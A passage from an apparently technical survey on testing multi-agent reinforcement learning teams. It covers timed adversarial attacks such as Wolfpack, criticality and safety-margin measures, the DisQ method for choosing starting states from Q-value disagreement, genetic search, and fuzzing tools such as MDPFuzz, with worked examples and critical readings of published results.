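where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. They attacked whenever c(s) reached a threshold β, so a higher β meant fewer attacks. If the agent had Q-values instead of probabilities, they first converted them with the softmax function:

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The temperature T, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. At each chosen step, they altered the screen image slightly to make the agent take its least preferred action. Across five games, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

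Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, timed their attacks using the value V(s), the total future reward the agent expects. To disrupt the agent when it was close to scoring in Pong, they attacked only when V(s) was above 1.4. The resulting 120 or so perturbations per episode did far more damage than about 125 perturbations spaced ten frames apart.

The two measures can select different moments. In this invented example, the agent has two actions, T is 1, and V is the higher Q-value:

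| Situation | Better action's Q-value | Worse action's Q-value | V | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortably ahead | 20 | 19.5 | 20 | 0.24 |
| About to lose a point | 3 | −5 | 3 | 0.999 |
| About to lose the game | 3 | −45 | 3 | 1.000 |

A rule to attack when V is above 10 selects only the first situation, where a mistake lowers the expected return by 0.5. The probability gap selects the other two, but it hardly distinguishes a mistake that lowers the return by 8 from one that lowers it by 48, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The difference between the Q-values would rank all three correctly.

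### Comparing the measures with real damage

An agent can also be confident when its choice doesn't matter. If two routes are equally good and it takes one of them 97% of the time, c is 0.94. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) point out in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that such measures produce both false alarms and misses, and that earlier evaluations mostly penalised the false alarms. If attacks at the selected moments do a lot of damage, the tester knows that those moments mattered, but not how many other dangerous moments the measure missed.

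They therefore defined the true criticality of a moment as the average loss when the agent acts at random for n steps from time t:

true criticality = E[R, normal policy] − E[R, random actions from t to t + n − 1],

where R is the total discounted reward from time t onwards. To estimate it, a tester saves the simulator's state at time t and runs the episode normally. The tester then reloads the state many times and runs it with random actions. The runs don't have to reach the end of a long episode. If the losses are spread evenly over time, stopping after h steps leaves out a share γʰ of the discounted loss. With γ = 0.99, 459 steps are enough to keep this share below 1%.

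Making this estimate with a hundred trials at every step of a 25-step episode would take 2,500 runs, more than twice the 1,000 episodes that Gross and colleagues allowed for a whole test. Grushin and colleagues used the estimate to calibrate a measure that needs less computation and is based on the 2017 gap. They then used the calibrated measure to calculate a safety margin, the largest number of random actions after which the agent's loss will, with high confidence, still be within a chosen limit.

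In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest safety margins contained 47% of one agent's losses. An easily computed measure could therefore find many of the dangerous moments, though more than half of the losses happened outside that 5%. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper on the same approach, notes that the relation between such measures and true criticality is often noisy.

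### Why a confident agent is a poor guide to a team

These measures become less useful with several agents. Suppose that each of ten agents has a strong preference in 25% of steps, independently of the others. At least one agent then has a strong preference in 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94% of steps, so a tester who attacks whenever any agent has a strong preference attacks almost all the time.

An agent may strongly favor one action even when its choice matters little to the team. For example, a marine in StarCraft may strongly favor shooting an enemy over walking away, but if three teammates are about to kill that enemy anyway, walking away does the team almost no harm.

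An agent can also be indifferent between actions when the choice matters a great deal. In the earlier game where each agent chooses left or right, an agent whose partner went left half the time in training values both actions equally, so c is zero even though its choice decides whether the two collide.

Other moments are critical only if several agents err together. Zhu and colleagues measure this as the difference between the joint effect of the errors and the sum of their separate effects:

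coupling = Δ_joint − (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ).

Coupling has been applied to safety costs, but it also works for lost reward. Suppose two units guard a healer and either could do so alone. If one guard leaves by mistake, the team loses no reward. If both leave and the team loses the healer, along with 10 points of reward, the coupling is the joint loss minus the two individual losses, or 10 − 0 − 0 = 10. A tester who checks the guards one at a time would consider the moment harmless.

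The damage also depends on what the teammates do next. Zhu and colleagues proved that when a team is exactly at its safety limit, the unperturbed agents can offset a small rise in cost caused by the victims, provided that the unperturbed agents' actions affect the cost. The proof doesn't show that the agents will find such a response. To predict the damage, a tester has to follow the error for several steps and include the teammates' responses.

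### How Wolfpack follows an error through the team

The Wolfpack attack of Lee and colleagues, whose effect on QMIX teams appeared earlier, does this by disturbing one agent and then the teammates most likely to help it. It works as follows:

1. Choose the first victim at random. Replace its action with the one that gives the lowest joint action-value, Q_tot, if the other agents act normally.
2. Calculate the drop in value, ΔQ_tot = Q_tot(s, **a**) − Q_tot(s, **ã**), where **a** is the normal joint action and **ã** contains the victim's wrong action.
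3. For each teammate j, calculate how a learning step that reduced this drop would change its Q-values: Q̃ⱼ = Qⱼ − α ∂ΔQ_tot/∂Qⱼ.
4. Convert the old and new Q-values into probabilities p and q with softmax, and measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)].
5. Select the m teammates with the largest divergence. In each of the next three steps, replace their actions with the ones that give the lowest Q_tot.

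The learning step is hypothetical, and the attacker uses it only to guess which teammates would change their behaviour to help. If one teammate's probabilities for two actions would move from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.40), the divergence is 0.020. If another's would move from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.91, 0.09), the divergence is 0.0006, so the attacker selects the first teammate.

In one battle with ten units a side, Lee and colleagues compared attacking the four teammates chosen by divergence with attacking the four whose observations were most similar to the victim's. Most of the similar teammates were the wrong ones to attack, and a healer and a guard remained free and saved the victim. The four chosen by divergence were the healer, the guard and two units that were shooting at the victim's attackers, and attacking them led to the victim's death.

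A battle between eight marines on each side shows how late the damage can appear. The first wrong action came at step 5, and the follow-up attack lasted from step 6 to step 8. The victim then came under concentrated fire between steps 10 and 19 and eventually died. A tester who looked only at the step after each wrong action would have missed the damage.

VDN adds up the agents' Q-values, so a teammate's Q-value contributes the same amount to both terms of ΔQ_tot and cancels out. Taken literally, the formula in step 3 therefore predicts zero response from every teammate. With QMIX the responses can differ, because its mixing network is non-linear. Yet with VDN, Wolfpack still cut the teams' average win rate from 95.6% to 44.1%. Either the software calculates something slightly different from the published formula, or attacking several agents causes much of the damage regardless of which agents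 are attacked.

### Choosing when to start

Wolfpack scores each possible starting time by adding up the drops over the four steps of the attack:

ΔQ_WP(t) = ΔQ_tot(t) + ΔQ_tot(t + 1) + ΔQ_tot(t + 2) + ΔQ_tot(t + 3).

Suppose a team expects a total reward of 20. The first wrong action lowers this to 17, and the three follow-up steps lower it to 11, 9 and 8. The drops of 3, 6, 2 and 1 add up to 12, the difference between 20 and 8. If the value estimates were exact and the team didn't discount later rewards, this sum would equal the average loss from the whole attack. A measure based on the first step alone would score this moment 3, and might rank it below a moment where the team immediately loses 5 but can prevent any further loss.

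To calculate the score, the tester needs to know which states would follow an attack. Simulating an attack from every step would be slow, so Lee and colleagues train a Transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, on recorded episodes to predict the next state and the agents' next observations. The attacker uses these predictions to work out the agents' normal actions and the harmful replacements, then predicts another step. A second Transformer learns to predict the scores directly from past states, which is faster during tests.

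An earlier single-agent method, the Critical Point Attack of 2020, takes a similar approach. It predicts future states and chooses the attack that would do the most damage, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024). Wolfpack also accounts for how teammates respond.

Finally, the attacker compares the score for attacking now with the scores for the following 19 steps. The probability of attacking now is

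P(t) = exp(ΔQ_WP(t)/T) / Σ exp(ΔQ_WP(k)/T), with k running from t to t + 19.

If all 20 scores are equal, the probability is 5%. A window of only three steps shows the effect of the temperature T:

| Scores for now and the next two steps | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 98% | 84% | 39% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.2% | 4% | 29% |

At a low temperature, the attacker almost always waits for the best moment, while a high temperature makes its timing close to random. Lee and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5.

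### Does the timing make a difference?

The attack also worked on teams trained with VDN and with QPLEX, another method that combines the agents' values into a team value. The average win rates on six StarCraft maps were:

| Training | No attack | Random attack | Trained attackers, one victim at a time | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 95.6% | 77.8% | 73.8% | 44.1% |
| QPLEX | 98.4% | 62.3% | 57.2% | 33.1% |

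These comparisons favour Wolfpack because the budget limits how many steps an attacker can disrupt, not how many actions it overrides. On the map with eight marines, each attack lasted four steps and had three follow-up victims. Wolfpack could therefore override 10 actions per attack (one in the first step and three in each of the next three), while an attack on one agent at a time could override only four.

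Lee and colleagues' ablation study, which replaced parts of the attack one at a time, is a fairer test of the timing. With the same total number of attacks, starting at random moments did less damage to ordinary QMIX teams than starting at moments the planner chose. Choosing both the victims and the moments at random did much less damage than the full method, even with the same number of follow-up victims.

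The timing of an attack therefore matters, as well as the number of agents attacked. However, the study used only two maps, chosen because the differences between methods were largest there, so the benefit may be smaller on other maps.

### Training teams to withstand Wolfpack

Lee and colleagues used a training method called WALL, which exposes teams to Wolfpack attacks as the agents learn. They started with teams that had trained normally with QMIX for a million steps, then trained them with WALL for three million more. Teams trained with other methods, including ROMANCE and ERNIE, started from the same point. ROMANCE trains a team against a varied set of attackers that target one agent at a time. ERNIE encourages agents to act consistently when their observations or actions change slightly.

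| Training | No attack | Random attack | Trained attackers, one victim at a time | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL teams even did better than ROMANCE teams against the type of attack ROMANCE uses in training, and their performance in undisturbed battles did not drop. Under Wolfpack, WALL teams won 91.0% of battles with VDN and 92.6% with QPLEX. In recorded battles, the agents that the attacker left alone moved forward to protect the first victim or spread out to divide the enemy's fire.

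Training against attacks doesn't always help this broadly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, observe that existing methods often overfit to the perturbations of observations used in training. WALL's results against other attackers are evidence that it doesn't overfit to the attack it was trained on. But all these attacks override actions in the same game, so the results don't show how WALL teams would cope with noisy sensors.

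The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues tuned the attack settings for WALL but took the competing methods' settings from the original papers. Their paper also gives conflicting attack budgets for two of the six maps, four steps in one place and eight in another.

Training against a less damaging attack sometimes produced a more robust team. WALL teams became more robust when the first victim was random than when the attacker chose the agent whose error lowered Q_tot the most. On the map with eight marines, three follow-up victims worked better than four, because attacking four made it too hard for the team to learn.

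### Wrong estimates and repeated failures

Wolfpack can find critical states only if its value estimate is accurate. Unlike RTCA, it relies on the Q_tot learned in training, which may be inaccurate after several wrong actions in a row because they may lead the team into states it has hardly ever visited. Wolfpack's Transformer adds its own errors because it has to score attacks that would start up to 19 steps later.

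Other signals based on Q-values have the same weakness. Gross and colleagues found that one such signal picked out fewer failures than random selection for some partly trained teams. If a team has unreliable Q-values, or none (as with MAPPO), the tester can measure criticality directly by saving a state, forcing the wrong actions from there and comparing the result with a normal run from the same state.

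Even accurate estimates can lead a tester to the same failure repeatedly. Because SMAC's starting positions are fixed, the highest score may come at nearly the same moment each time. In the example with scores of 4, 2 and 1 and a temperature of 0.5, a tester who replayed that position 1,000 times would attack immediately about 980 times. If the victim dies each time because its healer can't act, the tester has used the whole budget to find one weakness.

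Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. At very low temperatures, the attacks hit only a few specific steps, and the resulting teams were less robust to varied attacks. At very high temperatures, the attacks missed the critical steps too often.

Using a moderate temperature and choosing the first victims at random spreads the tests over more situations, but attacks at different moments can still expose the same weakness. To find different failures, a tester has to compare the failures themselves, or at least the team's behaviour in each run. MASTest, a testing method from 2024, therefore combines wrong actions at critical states with a search for varied behaviour.

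## Picking risky starting states from disagreement between agents

The attacks described so far change what agents observe or do. A tester can instead vary only the starting state of the episode. If the team then fails, the cause is either its own policies or the difficulty of that state.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) object in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that perturbations often lead to unrealistic states, and that they test robustness rather than whether the agent's ordinary behaviour meets its requirements. Starting tests from different states avoids the first problem as long as the tester uses only valid states. For example, in a parking task from Biagiola and Tonella's *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), a starting state is invalid if another car already occupies the target space,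 because no driver could park there.

### Random and genetic search

The simplest method draws starting states at random and runs the team from each. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that this can miss rare failures. If a team fails from one start in 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 random episodes has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

A genetic algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose later starts. It keeps a population of starting states and gives each one a fitness score, which is higher when the team's return is lower. The version that Gross and colleagues used works as follows:

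1. Draw 200 random starts and run one episode from each.
2. Select the two starts with the lowest returns as parents.
3. Make 200 new starts by taking each coordinate from one parent or the other. This is called crossover.
4. Change each coordinate of the new starts with probability 0.1, by a limited random amount. This is called mutation.
5. Replace the old population with the new starts, run them and return to step 2.

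In Simple Spread with two agents, four numbers give the agents' positions. If the parents are (0.2, 0.5, −0.1, −0.6) and (−0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3), crossover might produce (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.6), and mutation might then change 0.4 to 0.5.

A budget of 1,000 episodes allows five populations of 200 starts, and the first is random. The search also narrows quickly, because two parents with four coordinates can combine in only 16 ways and about two thirds of the new starts have no mutation. Roughly 130 of the 200 starts in each new population therefore share at most 16 sets of agent positions.

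The algorithm controls only the agents' positions, and the simulator places the landmarks at random each time, so these starts aren't identical. This makes the search less reliable, since a start may get a low return only because the landmarks happened to be far away, and its descendants don't inherit those landmarks. Gross and colleagues found that the agents' positions explained just 7.0% of the variance in returns in Simple Spread with two agents. They regard their genetic results as a lower bound on what such a search could achieve.

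Both methods have to run an episode to evaluate a starting state. To save runs, Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, trains a neural network on records from a single agent's training to predict whether the agent will fail from a given starting state. The genetic search uses this prediction as its fitness score, and the tester runs episodes only from the states where failure seems most likely.

Indago found 50% more failures than an earlier method that used the same kind of predictor to choose from a large set of random starts. The predictions were often wrong. In the parking task, only 24% of the starts that the network predicted would fail did fail, and it identified only 17% of all failures. Inaccurate predictions can still help a search if they lead it towards harder starts.

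Indago can also begin its search from starting states where the agent failed in training. *DreamTest* (2026) notes that such a search can return a recorded starting state unchanged. It also predicts failures from training records, and it excludes exact repeats from its count of new failures.

### How DisQ selects starts

Gross and colleagues' method, DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), also skips unpromising starts, but it uses the Q-values that the agents already calculate instead of a separate predictor. Agents that share a reward should estimate similar returns from the same state, so a large disagreement suggests that something is wrong.

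Let Mᵢ be agent i's highest Q-value at the starting state s. The total disagreement is the sum of the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Mᵢ − Mⱼ|, with each pair i < j counted once.

Suppose three agents' highest Q-values in a starting state are −30, −34 and −45. The pairwise differences add up to D(s) = 4 + 15 + 11 = 30. If the third value is −36 instead, D(s) = 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. With a threshold λ of 22, the tester runs the first starting state and skips the second. Gross and colleagues call a disagreement above λ a Q-value gap.

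With three agents, D(s) is twice the difference between the highest and lowest values, so the middle value has no effect. Six agents form 15 pairs instead of three, which tends to make D(s) larger, so each team needs its own threshold.

The full procedure is:

1. Run 25 episodes from random starts, record D(s) at the beginning of each and set λ to the 90th percentile of these values.
2. Generate a candidate start, either at random or with the genetic algorithm.
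3. Pass each agent's first observation through its network and calculate D(s).
4. Run the episode if D(s) > λ. Otherwise discard the start. In a genetic search, give it the worst possible fitness so that it cannot become a parent.

Twenty-five values give a rough estimate of the 90th percentile. The threshold should let through 10% of random starts, but in repeated calibrations it let through 12.8% on average. The middle 90% of calibrations ranged from 4.4% to 24.6%. With 250 values, that range narrowed to 7.4% to 13.7%.

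Calibration doesn't require any complete episodes, since D(s) depends only on the starting state. Gross and colleagues calculated D(s) for 10,000 starts per team to check their thresholds, but still used 25 episodes of each test budget for calibration. A tester could calibrate on the larger sample instead, with almost no extra computation.

### What the experiments found

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four environments: Speaker Listener, Coin Collector, Simple Spread with two to six agents, and Knight Wizard Zombies, a grid game in which a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals the knight. For each environment and number of agents, they trained one team with a shared Q-network (centralised) and another with separate Q-networks (decentralised), which gave 16 teams.

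Each method had a budget of 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every test 25 times. A start that DisQ discarded still counted towards the budget, so the DisQ methods ran only 11% to 39% of the 25,000 possible episodes. The failure threshold was again the 5th percentile of returns under random testing.

The results for the decentralised Speaker Listener team were among the best:

| Method | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
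|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

Genetic search with DisQ found about 80% as many failures as random testing in less than a fifth as many episodes. Plain genetic search found the most failures in total, and more than genetic search with DisQ for each of the 16 teams. DisQ is therefore mainly useful when each episode is slow or expensive to run. The experiment doesn't show how many failures genetic search with DisQ would find if it kept generating candidates until it had run as many episodes as the other methods.

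Failure rates varied widely between teams. Random testing had a failure rate of about 5% in most cases, but the rate was 8.6% with the centralised Coin Collector team and slightly higher than 5% in a few other cases.

| Environment and number of agents | Random with DisQ, centralised | Genetic, centralised | Genetic with DisQ, centralised | Random with DisQ, decentralised | Genetic, decentralised | Genetic with DisQ, decentralised |
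|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector, 2 | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, 2 | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Speaker Listener, 2 | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 | 5.5% | 8.7% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% | 8.4% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
| Simple Spread, 4 | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% | 7.6% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
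| Simple Spread, 5 | 6.8% | 19.2% | 22.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| Simple Spread, 6 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

Adding DisQ to random search raised the failure rate for 12 of the 16 teams, and 10 of these increases were statistically significant. Adding it to genetic search raised the rate for eight teams and lowered it for the other eight. Gross and colleagues conclude that DisQ improves both kinds of search in most settings, but by failure rate this is true only of random search.

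Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The significance test for failure rates treats every episode as independent, but most starting states in a genetic search descend from a few parents.

Larger gaps tended to go with worse results. In Simple Spread with two agents, Gross and colleagues set λ at different percentiles and compared the average returns of the selected starts. With random search, the rank correlation between percentile and return was −0.95 for the centralised team and −1.00 for the decentralised one. A tester with little time could therefore begin with the largest gaps. But these correlations use averages over many episodes, so they don't show how well the gap predicts the return of a single run.

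### Where DisQ fails

DisQ did worst with the centralised Simple Spread team of three. Plain genetic search found 5,166 failures in about 25,000 runs, a rate of 20.7%. With DisQ it found 215 in 3,648, or 5.9%. Only 3.4% of the random starts that DisQ selected failed, so starts with a gap were safer than average. The decentralised team of the same size showed no such reversal. Since a tester can't know in advance whether a gap will mean more failures or fewer, it makes sense to use some of the runs on starts without one.

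In Knight Wizard Zombies, neither DisQ nor genetic search made any practical difference. The wizard has little to do at the beginning, and the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variance in returns. To see whether gaps appeared later, Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 random episodes for each of four teams and calculated the disagreement at every step. They sorted the failures by when a gap first appeared:

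| Team | At the start | Only later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralised | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Simple Spread with 2 agents, centralised | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Simple Spread with 2 agents, decentralised | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |

About 10% of all starts have a gap, because λ is the 90th percentile. In Knight Wizard Zombies, failures were no more likely than other episodes to begin with a gap, and 63% to 85% of failures never showed one. No method that relies on this signal could find those failures, no matter when it checked. Even for the decentralised Simple Spread team, where DisQ worked well, almost 80% of failures began without a gap.

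A tester could instead look for gaps during the run. For the decentralised Simple Spread team, a gap appeared at some point in 81.8% of failures and 37.6% of other episodes. Since only about 6% of episodes failed, roughly one in eight episodes with a gap would be a failure. For the centralised team, gaps were about equally common in failures (26.2%) and other episodes (25.2%), so they would be almost useless for detecting failures. Monitoring also loses DisQ's main advantage of rejecting starts without running them.

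DisQ was unreliable with poorly trained teams too. Gross and colleagues tested two-agent Simple Spread teams at different stages of training. After 4,000 steps of decentralised training, genetic search had a failure rate of 25.6% without DisQ and 12.8% with it. After 32,000 steps, the rates were 9.5% without DisQ and 21.7% with it. With a centralised team trained for 10 million steps, 2.7% of the random starts that DisQ selected led to failure, about half the normal rate.

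Gross and colleagues explain that a gap is informative only when the Q-values are accurate. This can't be the whole explanation, because DisQ also raised the failure rate of genetic search from 30.8% to 41.3% with a centralised team that had trained for just 100 steps. That team's Q-values can hardly have been accurate. The gap may partly reflect the layout of the starting state, such as how differently the agents are placed.

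### Should the agents agree at all?

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that shows when DisQ's premise holds. If all the value estimates are accurate for the team's current policies, then

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(**h**, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ].

An agent's Q-value is the joint action-value averaged over the information that agent lacks, including its teammates' observations and actions. Two agents with different information can therefore give different estimates that are both correct.

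Disagreement between agents' value estimates is a reasonable sign of error in Simple Spread. In the Farama Foundation's default version, every agent starts at rest and sees all the landmarks and teammates, so they all begin with the same information. If they share one reward and follow fixed policies, accurate estimates would be equal, so a gap means at least one estimate is wrong.

In the code for Farama Foundation's *Simple Speaker Listener*, by contrast, the speaker observes only the goal's colour, which has three possible values. The listener observes where the landmarks are but not which one is the goal, and the first message it receives is blank. At the start, the speaker's highest Q-value can therefore take only three values, while the listener's depends on how far away the landmarks are.

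The decentralised team's average return was about −48. Suppose the speaker always estimates −48. If all the landmarks are close, the listener might correctly estimate −10, a gap of 38. If they are all far away, it might correctly estimate −120, a gap of 72. Neither agent is wrong in either case. The reward is minus the squared distance to the goal, so an accurate estimate can't be above zero, and any gap larger than 48 must come from a hard start.

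DisQ's best results may therefore come partly from selecting starts where the listener has far to travel. Even a perfect team would get a low return from some of these. A tester could check this by using only the listener's estimate to select starts and comparing the failure rate with DisQ's.

Gross and colleagues did not compare DisQ with the simpler rule of running the starts where the agents expect the lowest returns. One of the two cases they examined closely suggests that this rule might sometimes work as well. Two decentralised agents in Simple Spread both expected a return of around −95, far below their team's average of about −35, and the run scored −107. Their estimates differed by 9.57, above the threshold of 6.79, but the low estimates were a clearer sign of risk. In the other case, the agents' disagreement indicated a risk that their expected return of about −40 did not, and the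 run scored −83.

Agents may also have good reason to disagree if their rewards differ. In Simple Spread, Gross and colleagues varied the weight of the individual collision penalty from zero to 100%. The differences between testing methods shrank as the weight grew, but so did the returns. With decentralised training, genetic search with DisQ found average returns 32% below those of random testing when the penalty had no weight, and 33% below when its weight was 50%. The test also used only two agents, whose rewards are always equal, so it didn't cover cases where rewards differ.

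The average returns in this comparison suggest that the main Simple Spread experiments gave the individual penalty no weight. Gross and colleagues write that their reward functions penalise collisions, but in the Farama Foundation's version this setting removes the collision penalty. If the experiments used this setting, their low returns came from uncovered landmarks, and collisions lowered returns only when they kept agents away from landmarks.

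DisQ also needs Q-values that measure the same thing for every agent. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2023) explains that in VDN and QMIX, each agent estimates its own contribution to the team's value. Two VDN agents can represent the same team value of 20 as 10 + 10, which would give a D(s) of 0, or as 18 + 2, which would give a D(s) of 16.

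MAPPO agents have no Q-values to compare, and they normally share one critic. MADDPG agents can have separate critics, but these rate joint actions, not each agent's own action. Gross and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, comparing those critics' ratings of the joint action the team would take.

EMAX, a method by Schäfer and colleagues, avoids the problem of different observations by training several value functions for each agent, usually five, and measuring how much their estimates differ for the same observation. If two agents must lift a heavy object together, the reward for trying to lift it depends on what the partner does, so the estimates tend to differ for longer than they do for ordinary movement. EMAX uses this disagreement to guide exploration during training. A tester might use it to find starting states where the agents depend on each other, but would have to train the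 extra value functions first.

Agents can also fail when they agree. In the earlier example with two landmarks, both agents stayed where they were because they had the same over-optimistic estimate. D(s) was therefore zero, and DisQ would have skipped this coordination failure.

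## Searching for many different failures

Searches such as the genetic algorithm described earlier tend to find the same failure repeatedly. A tester can therefore report a thousand failures that all come from one weakness.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how far the number of failures can diverge from their variety. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs, many of them small changes to earlier ones. Kang and colleagues gave five fuzzing methods and random testing 12 hours each to make a simulated car crash or miss its destination. The averages over five runs were:

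| Method | How it chooses tests | Failures | Groups of starting conditions | Groups of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | Changes starts where small changes affect the reward most | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | Prefers situations that a network predicts badly | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual starts with a diffusion model | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
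| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures with different behaviour | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures, but they fell into only two groups of behaviour. Random testing found about half as many, spread across about six groups. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if the runs had different starts or different paths, so the failure counts include near-copies.

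To count the groups, they reduced the data to fewer dimensions and ran a clustering algorithm. The score they used to choose the number of clusters is defined only for two or more, so a result of 2.0 may mean that the algorithm found no finer structure. Some results also varied widely, and the standard deviation of CureFuzz's number of behaviour groups was 71% of the mean.

All these tests involved single agents. Kang and colleagues left out methods designed for teams because those methods rely on measures, such as team diversity, that don't apply to a single agent.

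### What counts as a different failure

The most direct measure is the distance between two runs. If sₜ and s′ₜ are their states at step t, and both last T steps, then

d = (1/T) Σ ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖.

The distance between starting states can mislead when a team has interchangeable agents. In the two-landmark example, the agents start at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) and both go left. If the tester swaps their starting positions and both still go left, the failure is the same. But each agent now starts 1 unit from where it did before, so the distance between the two starting states is √2. The tester has to match up the agents before comparing the runs. MASTest measures the variety of individual agents' behaviour separately from that of the team.

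Comparing every new run with all the earlier ones also takes time. In a driving task in *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021), comparing one run with 1,000 others took 54 seconds, and comparing it with 3,000 took 157 seconds. *MDPFuzz* instead estimated how densely the earlier runs covered the relevant states, which took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of runs.

Another option is to measure how widely the tests are spread. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this by estimating the entropy of the starting states:

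H = C + (d/n) Σ ln εₖ(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of tests, d is the number of coordinates in a start, and εₖ(xᵢ) is twice the distance from start xᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour. C depends only on n, k and d. Doubling all the distances raises H by d ln 2, or about 1.39 for starts with two coordinates.

Varied starting conditions don't guarantee varied failures. In a test with a two-legged robot, Kang and colleagues found that SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from 8.0 groups of starting conditions but showed only 2.0 groups of behaviour, while QDFuzz's came from 2.0 groups and showed 16.4 groups of behaviour. Lin and colleagues tested QDFuzz's quality-diversity approach on a pole-balancing task and measured an entropy of −4.35, far below random testing's 0.21. A tester could rank this approach near the top or near the bottom for diversity, depending on the measure.

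Mouret (2018) explains in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that a well-spread set of behaviours corresponds to a well-spread set of solutions only if the mapping between them is linear. For the same reason, a small region of starting states may contain several different failures.

Differences in behaviour are probably more useful to a developer, but they don't prove that the causes differ. Kang and colleagues looked at four of the robot's crashes. The two from one group were forward falls after slow, unstable steps, and the two from another were backward falls. This supports the grouping, though four chosen examples are weak evidence about thousands of crashes.

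### MDPFuzz and unfamiliar runs

MDPFuzz was an early attempt to include novelty in the search itself. It requires no access to the agents' networks and changes only the starting state. The original version works as follows:

1. Sample random starting states for two hours to create a pool.
2. Estimate the sensitivity of each start, |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖, where r is its return and r′ is the return after a small random change Δ.
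3. Choose a start with probability proportional to its sensitivity, change it slightly and run the agent.
4. If the run ends in a crash, record the new start as a failure.
5. Otherwise, add the new start to the pool if its return is lower than that of the start it came from, or if the run was unfamiliar. Return to step 3.

If three starts have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, the search chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Starts that cause a crash do not enter the pool, so the search never changes them. It can still find nearly identical crashes by changing the same safe start many times.

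To decide whether a run is unfamiliar, MDPFuzz calculates its density:

p = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ).

These terms come from two statistical models of the earlier runs, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A low density means few earlier runs were similar. Pang and colleagues count a run as unfamiliar if its density is below 0.01. In their illustration, a run's density rises from 0.008 to 0.048 after the models learn from it, so a similar run would no longer count as unfamiliar.

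One of the five test subjects for MDPFuzz was a team of three agents in Simple Spread. MDPFuzz changed the agents' starting positions and counted any collision between them as a crash. In 12 hours it tried about 531,200 changed starts and found about 81 crashes, or roughly one per 6,600 starts.

These numbers are unreliable. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found two serious bugs in the code for this task. The pool stored references to the simulator's states instead of copies, so each saved start turned into the final state of its run. Later tests began where earlier ones had ended, and many were probably very short. The code also failed to apply the small changes needed to estimate sensitivity. With the bugs left in, Mazouni and colleagues got results consistent with the published ones, which suggests that the original experiments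 had the same bugs. After they fixed both, the program ran fewer than half as many tests.

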